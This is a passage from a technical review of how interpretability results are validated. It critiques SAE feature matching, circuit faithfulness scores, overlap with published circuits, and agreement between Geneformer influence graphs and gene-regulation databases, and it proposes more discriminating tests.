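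Bal says the re-run changed the counts but not the qualitative finding. That is fair for the good SAE, but the poor SAE's recovery rose from 11% to 82%, even though the three original seeds had a standard deviation of only six percentage points. The new computing settings alone seem unlikely to explain such a large change. The re-run's 9% and 17% are better estimates of how often a close match is inert, but they come from one training run of each SAE.

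All five inert matches in the re-run have the same cause. The toy model can store two inputs on one axis, pointing in opposite directions. In the good SAE, one feature was the best match for inputs 1 and 8. It activated whenever input 1 was on and never for input 8, because an SAE activation can't be negative. But when Bal forced it to a negative value, the output for input 8 rose 310 times as much as the other outputs changed on average.

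These matches passed only because Bal ignored the sign. If a match had to point the same way as the input, the good SAE would have 20 matches, none of them inert. Another of its 128 features may represent input 8 with a slightly lower similarity, but Bal's procedure keeps only the closest match.

For influence graphs, this matters mainly when researchers match features by direction, such as when comparing two dictionaries. They should require the same sign and check that the matched features activate on the same inputs. Labels based on activations, like Kendiukhov's, avoid this error.

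Bal also tested a published SAE for GPT-2 small against 83 concepts. Only seven passed a lower threshold of 0.5. One of those was inert, but seven is too few to estimate a rate.

### Faithfulness can favour the worse circuit

Researchers often test a proposed circuit by replacing every signal from outside it with a resampled value, an average or zero, and checking whether the model's output stays the same. A circuit that preserves the output is called faithful.

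Geng and colleagues argue that the replacements also disturb the components inside the circuit, an effect they call context distortion. Suppose a component always finds the right answer when a signal from outside the circuit has its usual value. Resampling the signal may do no harm, because its value is similar in other prompts, but zeroing it makes the component fail. Another circuit that is right 70% of the time regardless of the signal would get a higher faithfulness score under zeroing, even though it is worse under resampling.

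To see how often this happens, they used four tasks in language models with published circuits and ten InterpBench models. They made rival circuits of the same size by exchanging between one component and 75% of the known circuit for others. The faithfulness score was the closeness of the circuit's output probabilities to the full model's. They then measured how often each circuit gave the full model's answer on new prompts, always under resampling. (For Greater-Than, which asks for a year later than the one in the prompt, they counted valid answers instead.)

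This table shows how often faithfulness preferred the circuit that did worse on the new prompts, when comparing two rivals:

| Task | Resampling | Average | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring completion | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |
| InterpBench, range over ten models | 0.7–16.3% | 1.1–21.6% | 8.4–70.2% |

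For one InterpBench model, zero ablation ranked a rival circuit above the known one in 71.7% of comparisons. On average, those rivals reproduced 61 percentage points fewer of the model's answers than the known circuit did.

Circuits found by discovery algorithms have the same problem. Across four algorithms and the four language-model tasks, faithfulness under resampling was higher for the worse circuit in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. The average loss in those pairs was only about one or two points, and with 100 test prompts, some of the reversals could be noise in the measure of which circuit is better. Noise is much less likely to explain the 25.5-point average loss on Greater-Than under zeroing.

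However, the test on new prompts also replaces outside signals, so the zeroing results partly measure whether two kinds of replacement agree. The known InterpBench circuits scored 97% to 100% on this test, which is some reason to trust it as a measure of behaviour, but it doesn't reliably identify the mechanism. One algorithm, EAP-IG, found circuits of the same size that on average scored higher than the known circuit in nine of the ten models and equalled it in the other, so choosing by behaviour alone would usually have meant rejecting the correct circuit.

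To test whether context was responsible, Geng and colleagues took 100 wrongly ranked pairs and restored some of the outside signals to their normal values. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs, both on the prompts used to choose the signals and on new ones. But they tried up to 50 sets of signals for each pair. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how easily restoring signals can reverse any ranking.

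These error rates don't apply directly to Kendiukhov's edges, because ablating a single feature leaves most of the context intact. They are more relevant to tests of a whole influence graph that switch off every feature outside it.

### Overlap with published circuits

Researchers can also check a circuit by comparing it with one that people worked out by hand. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) used their CircuitKIT software to run six discovery algorithms on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. They compared each algorithm's 15 highest-ranked components with 15 attention heads from the published circuit. Three gradient-based methods each found nine or ten of the heads. CD-T found none, but its circuit scored 0.894 for faithfulness when signals from outside the circuit were replaced with signals from altered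 prompts, and 1.000 when they were set to zero.

This is weaker evidence than it appears for a faithful circuit that shares nothing with the published one. Twelve of CD-T's 15 components were MLP blocks, which couldn't match because the published list contains only heads. The other three were heads, and three heads picked at random from GPT-2 small's 144 would miss all 15 published ones 72% of the time.

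The faithfulness scores are also for a larger circuit than these 15 components. The circuit in a sample run in the paper has 46 components. If the software kept 70% of components, as it did for a Llama model at the same setting, the circuit would have about 109 of GPT-2 small's 156. A circuit of either size could include published heads that ranked below the top 15. The result therefore shows that CD-T ranks components differently, but it doesn't show that the model can do IOI without the published heads.

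In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an agent that removes connections from GPT-2 small while keeping the remaining circuit faithful. For six behaviours the agent was not trained on, its circuits contained 42 of the 44 published components. Khadka takes this as evidence that the circuits capture the real mechanism.

The agent's circuits are large, however, containing 480 to 1,175 of the 3,000 candidate connections. If the candidates were spread evenly over the model's 158 nodes, each node would be the source of about 19. A random choice of 480 connections would then include at least one from about 96% of the nodes, so a random circuit could also recover about 42 of the 44 components. The real candidates are probably less evenly spread, but a random baseline is necessary here too. Khadka's other controls are better evidence that the chosen connections matter, because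 removing the circuit destroyed the behaviour and random circuits of the same size were not faithful.

Published circuits can also be incomplete. In Geng and colleagues' test, the published circuit for docstring completion gave the full model's answer only 34% of the time, and circuits found by three of the four algorithms did slightly better on average. The published circuit may be missing components, or the replaced signals may disrupt it. A component that appears in a newly found circuit but not in the published one could be an error or a discovery, as with an edge missing from TRRUST.

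### Known models and databases compared

Two models can produce the same outputs in different ways. The program that computes the fraction of "x" tokens could instead mark every token that isn't "x", average the marks and subtract the result from 1. A reference network that describes only the task would be the same for both models. But their influence graphs should differ, because ablating the marks lowers the final fraction in the original model and raises it in the new one. Unlike a database, a model whose computation is known can therefore show whether a graph describes the right computation.

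When a model's computation is known, researchers can also count false and missing edges and change one condition at a time. For example, they could add superposition and see how many more true edges the ablation procedure misses.

A method that succeeds on a built model may still fail on Geneformer. Built models are small and follow short programs, while a trained network may spread one calculation over many partly redundant paths. Gupta and colleagues found that circuit-discovery methods behave similarly on their models and on naturally trained ones. But when Geng and colleagues compared pairs of discovered circuits under resampling, faithfulness ranked the worse circuit higher in 18.0% of pairs for the language-model tasks and only 8.7% for InterpBench. Error rates from built models could therefore be too low, although the tasks and circuits also differed, so model type may not be the cause.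 Failure on a built model is more informative, because a procedure that can't recover a two-step program is unlikely to work on Geneformer.

Unlike a compiled program for counting letters, databases and perturbation experiments can test a graph of Geneformer itself. They can show whether a feature's top genes belong to a real pathway, and whether an edge predicts the effect of turning down a gene in a cell.

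A researcher could combine the two kinds of evidence by simulating cells from an invented gene network and using InterpBench's training method to build two versions of a small gene model, each with a known circuit. One circuit would follow the links in the gene network, while the other would make the same predictions in a different way. If the influence graph matched the gene network equally well in both versions, that match would not be evidence of how the model works.

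## From agreement with the world to claims about the model

Suppose a researcher finds that Geneformer's influence graph matches a reference network far more often than chance would allow. It is tempting to conclude that the graph is an accurate account of how Geneformer works. Put as carefully as possible, that inference needs five premises:

1. The labels correctly describe what the features represent.
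2. The edges measure influence inside the model.
3. The reference network is true, and it records the same kind of relation as the edges.
4. The agreement is greater than chance and simple baselines would produce.
5. Such agreement would be unlikely unless the model computes with the relations in the reference network.

Therefore the graph describes the model's computation.

The database describes cells, while the graph is meant to describe Geneformer, a neural network. The two will agree if Geneformer has learned how cells work and the graph has captured what it learned. They can also agree because the graph's labels come from curated databases, regardless of what Geneformer computes. The argument from agreement is appealing because the graph and the database seem to have separate origins. Curators built the database from published experiments without looking at Geneformer, and the ablations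 didn't use the database's links.

### Labels and influence

The argument holds even if some labels are wrong, because random labelling errors reduce the measured agreement without creating false agreement above chance. Suppose that 20% of a graph's edges would match the reference with perfect labels, compared with 2% of random pairs. If 30% of the labels are wrong at random, both labels are right on 49% of the edges, so about 0.49 × 20% + 0.51 × 2% = 10.8% of the edges match, which is still over five times the chance rate.

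Systematic errors can create agreement. If genes with general roles lead to both ends of an edge being labelled with the same inappropriate term, as seems to have happened with "Nervous System Development" in leukaemia cells, the edge counts as a match because of the error.

Even an accurate label may not tell us whether the model uses the feature. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) makes this point about automated scores for feature descriptions, which measure their quality but can't separate genuine features from spurious patterns. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons for the study of neural networks from a parallel in neuroscience. Researchers can decode the category of an object from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of those parts predict how people categorize it.

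The claim that edges measure influence has much better support, because researchers ablate a feature and measure what changes in the model. The kind of influence remains uncertain. Hu and colleagues give the example of a brain region involved in birdsong. Suddenly silencing it in zebra finches disrupts singing at once, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden loss also disturbs other regions that depend on it, so the immediate effect exaggerates what the region itself contributes. Ablating a feature is also a sudden loss, and the later layers have no chance to adapt through training.

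Researchers often leave such assumptions unstated, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability. They may assume, for example, that an intervention doesn't activate a dormant parallel circuit, or that a feature has no simpler parts. A match with TRRUST can't confirm either assumption. Regardless of what TRRUST lists, further ablations are needed to test whether one feature influences another in Geneformer.

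### Regulation in a cell and inference in a model

A few false links in the reference would do little harm, because random errors lower the agreement just as random labelling errors do. A more serious problem is that the reference and the graph record different kinds of relation. A link in TRRUST means that a transcription factor changes how much of a target gene's product a cell makes, whereas an edge in the graph means that one quantity affects another as a network computes a prediction.

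These relations can run in opposite directions. Suppose factor F is active in 10% of cells. Its target T is highly expressed in 90% of those cells and in 20% of the others, which comes to 27% of all cells. Geneformer's training hides some genes and asks the model to predict them from the rest:

| What the model can see | What it has to predict | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
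| F is active | T is high | 27% | 90% |
| T is high | F is active | 10% | 33% |

A good predictor needs both rows, although only F regulates T. A model that used this regulatory relation perfectly could therefore have edges from T's features to F's. A comparison that required edges to match TRRUST's direction would count these edges as errors.

Knockdown experiments come closer to ablation, but they don't measure quite the same thing either. Kendiukhov lists as a limitation of the CRISPRi comparison that the screen records steady-state changes in expression, not the immediate response. The cell has had time to adjust before those changes are measured, whereas the ablation measures effects within one pass through the network.

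The best reply is that the two relations don't have to be identical. Regulation helped generate the expression data, so a network that predicts the data well plausibly represents regulation, but we can't infer from this what the representation should look like. Hu and colleagues point out that a model may use different computations from those that generated its training data, so we can't assume that the two correspond.

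A researcher can address this by stating in advance how the relation should appear in the model. For example, if Geneformer uses the fact that F activates T, then ablating F's feature should lower the predicted expression of T in cells where F is visible and T is hidden. This rule gives a TRRUST link a definite meaning inside the model, and the prediction can turn out to be false. Most comparisons use the looser shared-term criterion, which avoids the problem of direction.

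### Chance, baselines and the choice of comparison

For the gene models, nobody has yet shown that agreement exceeds chance and simple baselines. Matches for individual genes are close to chance, the share of edges with a common term has no published chance level, and the null model for the overlap between Geneformer and scGPT may be too weak.

The researcher may also have had many comparisons to choose from. With five databases, four criteria for agreement and three thresholds for drawing an edge, there are 60 possible scores. If the scores were independent and the graph had no relation to the databases, about three would pass a 5% significance test. Real scores would be far from independent, but it still matters which one the researcher publishes.

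*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) borrows a remedy from other fields and reports results for circuits found in models under every defensible combination of choices. It concludes that the evidence doesn't hold up when those choices change. Influence graphs should be tested the same way. A match with the reference under 50 of the 60 combinations would be much stronger evidence than one good score.

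### Agreement without the relation

The fifth premise is the weakest. Suppose a model stores only how often each pair of genes is active together. Suppose also that F in the earlier example activates another gene, U, with the same probabilities as T. T and U don't affect each other, but when T is high, F is more likely to be active, so the probability that U is high rises from 27% to 43%. The model looks up this figure to predict U from T.

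An SAE trained on this model would probably find features for groups of genes that are active together, such as F, T and U. The database lists these three genes under one pathway, so the feature is labeled with that pathway. The same group has features at several layers, and ablating an early one weakens a later one, which adds an edge between two features that share a pathway label. This happens for thousands of other groups. Agreement with the database is therefore high, and much higher than with shuffled labels, although the model has no information about which gene regulates which.

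The graph in this example is correct, since the early feature does influence the later one and the model does work by association. But the argument doesn't distinguish the claim that the graph describes the model's computation from the claim that the model computes with the relations in the database. The first can be true while the second is false, and the agreement would then mislead a researcher about the second.

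It isn't good evidence for the first claim either. Suppose eight features at a later layer are labelled "mitosis", and a source feature affects three of them. There are 56 ways to choose three features out of eight, and all 56 graphs get the same score against the database, but at most one has the right edges. A comparison based on labels can't detect an error that moves an edge from one feature to another with the same label.

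The imaginary model is not far from Kendiukhov's own view of Geneformer and scGPT as models of co-expression.

### Disagreement without an error

Now imagine the opposite case, in which the training data mistakenly swaps the names of two transcription factors, A and B. Each has ten targets, with none in common. The model learns to predict A's targets from B and B's targets from A. A perfect method would find 20 edges that are all correct about the model, but none of them would be in TRRUST.

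A graph can therefore be right without agreeing with the reference network. People who use the argument don't have to deny this, and databases of expression data rarely swap gene names. But a correct graph can also disagree with the reference for more ordinary reasons. Single-cell models have features for technical signals in the data, such as differences between laboratories' procedures, and the edges from those features won't appear in any catalogue of biology. Language models learn common misconceptions, so a correct graph of one may include edges that an accurate reference lacks.

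The example matters most when researchers use the reference to improve the graph. Suppose they try several thresholds, label rules and SAEs, and keep the combination that agrees best with the reference. With the swapped factors, they would choose a faulty graph that happened to connect A to its real targets over the perfect one. Tuning for agreement favours graphs that resemble biology, whether or not the model itself resembles it.

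### How much agreement should change a belief

Bayes' rule gives a way to state how strong the evidence is. Let H be the claim that the model computes with the relations in the reference network. Then

P(H | agreement) = P(H) × P(agreement | H) / [P(H) × P(agreement | H) + P(not H) × P(agreement | not H)]

Suppose a researcher begins with a probability of 0.3 for H. If H is true, the chance of finding agreement is 0.8. If H is false, the model may still store co-occurrence and the labels may still favour a match, so the chance is 0.6. After finding agreement, the probability of H is

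0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.24 / 0.66 = 0.36

So the comparison has hardly changed the probability of H. If a different test had only a 0.1 chance of finding agreement when H is false, finding agreement would raise the probability of H to 0.24 / 0.31 = 0.77.

| | Chance of agreement if H is true | Chance of agreement if H is false | Probability of H after agreement | Probability of H after disagreement |
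|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose comparison | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Discriminating test | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.09 |

These numbers are only illustrations, but the updated probability depends mainly on how often agreement would occur if H were false. Kendiukhov's explanation of one finding implies that it would occur just as often. The two models have nearly identical shares of common terms, which Kendiukhov attributes to "a property of biological knowledge organization rather than any model-specific computation". If that is right, almost any model would give a similar figure, so the two likelihoods are equal and the probability of H stays at 0.3.

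The last column also limits how a researcher can interpret disagreement. If agreement raises the probability of H, disagreement has to lower it. A researcher therefore can't consistently count the matching edges as confirmation of the graph and the other 80% as discoveries, unless separate evidence supports the discoveries.

Kendiukhov's case rests on several comparisons, and several weak results can add up to strong evidence. Besides the shared terms, Kendiukhov relies on the overlap between the two models and on the overlap between ablation targets and co-activation targets, which he says "validates both methods". Three independent results, each with a probability of 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false, would together raise the claim's probability from 0.3 to about 0.50.

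However, independence here means that the results are unrelated once we know whether H is true. If H is false because the models store only co-occurrence, all three results are likely for the same reason. Both models learned which genes are active together, the labels reflect that pattern, and co-activation measures it directly. In that case, the second and third results add very little to the first. The evidence would accumulate faster if each new test ruled out a rival explanation that earlier tests left open.

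### Designing a more discriminating test

To get from 0.6 to 0.1, a test has to look at cases where regulation and co-occurrence lead to different predictions. One way is to match pairs of genes:

1. Take a factor F and a target T that TRRUST links.
2. Find a gene U that has no known link to F but is equally correlated with F in the training data. U should also have similar average expression and variance, and a similar number of publications.
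3. Ablate F's feature in cells where F is visible and both T and U are hidden.
4. Repeat this for many factors, and test whether T's feature changes more than U's.

If the model stores only pairwise co-occurrence, it should treat T and U the same. With a 5% significance threshold, it would pass the test about 5% of the time, or perhaps 10% if the matching is imperfect, which could explain a figure like 0.1. The 0.8 is the test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference, and depends on how many pairs and cells the researcher uses.

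The test should also use features that are active on a single gene, so that their labels don't depend on any database. If too few factors have such features, the researcher could take the labels from one kind of experiment and the links from another. The researcher should also fix the thresholds and the list of pairs in advance.

Passing this test would rule out pairwise co-occurrence but not every alternative. The model might have learned that T and F stay correlated when other genes are taken into account, while U and F don't. That pattern is richer than co-occurrence but not necessarily a representation of regulation. Researchers could also test how the model gets from T to U when they share a regulator. They would ablate T's feature twice, once alone and once with F's feature held at its normal value. The effect on U should disappear the second time if the model infers F's activity from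 T and then predicts U from F, but it should remain if the model uses a stored association between T and U.

Researchers could estimate the chance of agreement without H by building models that predict simulated cells well without using the regulatory links, then counting how many of the models' graphs pass.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists have a similar problem when they measure things they can't observe directly, such as anxiety. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods and comparing all the correlations. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which applies their approach to ergonomic assessments, explains the two main requirements. Convergent validity requires measurements of one trait by different methods to agree. Discriminant validity requires them to agree more closely than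 measurements of different traits do, even when those are made by the same method.

For an influence graph, the traits could be the effects of two processes, and the methods could be ablation in the model and knockdown in cells. Each measurement is a profile of how strongly the other processes respond. These correlations are invented:

| | Ablating DNA repair | Ablating protein breakdown |
|---|---|---|
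| Knocking down DNA repair | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Knocking down protein breakdown | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The two diagonal values, 0.55 and 0.52, are weaker evidence than they look that the graph has captured something real, because the model's DNA repair profile agrees almost as well with the wrong knockdown. If the two ablation profiles also have a correlation of 0.80 with each other, the choice of feature makes little difference to what responds, and the graph mostly shows which processes respond to any ablation. If the diagonal were the same but the other values were near 0.1, the graph would contain information about each process separately.

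Comparisons of influence graphs with databases have focused on convergence, but known results give reasons to worry about discrimination. Some of Geneformer's late features respond to about three-quarters of the ablated sources, and in real cells, a list of generally responsive genes predicts the effects of a knockdown better than attention weights do.

Labels can fail in the same way. In a published SAE for GPT-2 small, Bal found that a handful of features were the closest match for dozens of unrelated concepts, in each of three separately constructed sets of concepts. If a researcher matched a knowledge base to this SAE by direction, those few features would stand for many entries, and a single edge in the influence graph could match many links in the knowledge base.

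### What disagreement can mean

When an edge has no link in the reference, or a link has no edge, there are four main explanations:

| Explanation | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The graph is wrong | Repeat the ablation in new cells, and compare it with removing a random vector of the same size |
| A label is wrong | See whether ablating or amplifying the feature changes the predictions that the label would lead us to expect |
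| The reference is incomplete | Test the relation in a new experiment on cells |
| The model doesn't hold the relation | Change F in the input and see whether the model's prediction for T changes |

The last check is a good place to start because it doesn't need an SAE or a graph. If Geneformer's prediction for T stays the same whatever happens to F, a graph with no edge between them is right, and the database link is irrelevant to the model.

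If the prediction does change, the missing edge is a fault in the graph or in the SAE. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, that an interpretable substitute for a model can produce the same outputs by different means, so a mechanism missing from the substitute may still exist in the model. Similarly, a relation missing from an influence graph may still be in the part of the activations that the SAE leaves out.

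More than one of these explanations can apply at once. Kendiukhov acknowledges that a measure based on shared terms cannot detect new or poorly annotated biology, so some unmatched edges could be real discoveries. But it makes sense to rule out the first two explanations before testing an edge in a laboratory, because doing so only requires more runs of the model.

Some disagreements with the reference network are better evidence for a graph than a match would be. GPT-2, for example, mistakes Lagos for Nigeria's capital. If a graph has an edge from "Nigeria" to "Lagos", and ablating the "Nigeria" feature makes the wrong answer less likely, the graph has matched the model's own mistake, which a graph that only reflected true facts would have missed. Researchers could look for such cases by listing a model's systematic errors and then checking whether the graph predicts them. They would still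 have to rule out simple association.

### What a match is evidence for

Kendiukhov uses known biology to support the graph, then uses the graph to suggest new biology. Hu and colleagues think researchers should instead start with the model and establish the mechanism through experiments on it. The mechanism can then suggest hypotheses about the world, which researchers must test against independent evidence from outside the model.

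Their order avoids using the same facts both to build the graph and to test it. If a researcher chooses the thresholds that best match a set of knockdown results, the finished graph will match those results partly by design. Those results can then no longer be used to test what the graph implies about cells, though new knockdowns could be.

Kendiukhov's approach still has two uses that don't require the fifth premise. Comparing a graph with a database takes little compute, and a complete failure to match would be a warning. If a model predicted gene expression well but its graph had no relation to known pathways, we would suspect the labels or the code before the model. Agreement can also help to decide which of a million edges to investigate first.

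Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions for evaluating claims about a model's mechanisms: whether importance scores reflect causal effects, how much of the behaviour the explanation covers, how stable it is, whether the identified parts are necessary and sufficient, and whether people can understand and use it. Agreement with an outside catalogue is not one of the five. It might help with the last, by making an explanation easier to understand, but the other four depend on experiments with the model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) argues that claims about interpretability, faithfulness and usefulness need different tests. For example, SAE features can be useful in a classifier without showing what the original model computes.

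### More than one explanation can fit

The argument's conclusion, that the graph describes "the" computation, implies that only one description can be right. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to examine completely. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

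They ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then interpreted the neurons in each as logic gates and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per subnetwork, or about 45,500 in all. They also started with two different algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' steps under intervention. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a combined 159 places.

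When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks.

These totals probably overstate the problem for real models. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a subnetwork can reproduce the outputs fairly easily. Two subnetworks also count as different even if they differ by one connection. Méloux and colleagues accept that toy networks may not be representative, but they argue that someone has to show why the problem would disappear in larger ones. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

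An ablation graph avoids part of the problem because it doesn't require searching for a circuit that fits. Once the model, SAEs, cells and thresholds are fixed, the procedure gives one graph. But a different SAE can give a different graph, and the same edges can fit several explanations of what the features do. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that individual features vary between independently trained SAEs, while the subspaces they occupy are reproducible. Edges between groups of related features may therefore be more stable than edges between single features.

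Using a reference network to choose between explanations that fit the model equally well would be a mistake. It would favour whichever explanation looked most like biology, which is the wrong one in the case of the swapped transcription factors.

Results from later work on larger models are mixed. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that different groups of neurons can each be sufficient for the same behaviour, but that alternatives are less common when the model is confident in its answer. Researchers could therefore consider the model's confidence when choosing inputs for an influence graph. It is unclear whether the alternatives are the same mechanism in different places. *Explanation Multiplicity* cites work in which structurally distinct circuits carry out the same computation, but its own circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

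Some people will not mind having several explanations because they hold the pragmatic view, discussed by Méloux and colleagues, that an explanation only has to predict the model's behaviour or help to control it. On that view, researchers should test an influence graph by checking whether it predicts the effects of new interventions, and a match with TRRUST matters only if it improves those predictions.

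Another response, which Sun and Toneva take in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, is to compare two models without settling on a description of either. They make variants of each model by altering the parts that don't matter for a task, so the variants should work the same way as the original. If a model's internal representations are no closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other model, the two models probably share an interpretation.

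They tried this on six hand-coded methods for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count. The similarity score, which runs from 0 to 1, averaged 0.43 among the sorting methods and 0.01 between the sorting and counting methods. On the name-completion task, the score averaged at least 0.73 within the GPT-2 and Pythia families and 0.13 between them. Other researchers had found that the two families' circuits differ.

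This could be a better way to compare Geneformer and scGPT than counting the processes that both their graphs link, because it doesn't use database labels. The researcher would first need to choose a specific task for both models, such as predicting a hidden target from its transcription factor, and find out which parts of each model the task doesn't depend on.
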